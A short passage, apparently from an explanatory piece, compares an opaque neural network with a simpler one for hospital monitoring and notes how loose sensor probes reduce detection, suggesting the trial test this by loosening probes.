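That is hardly better than the simpler network, assuming engineers have made sure that loose probes do not affect it. If probes are loose a fifth of the time, the opaque network will detect only 85.5. The hospital could find this out by loosening some probes during the trial, as long as someone thought to ask what the network does when a reading is wrong.
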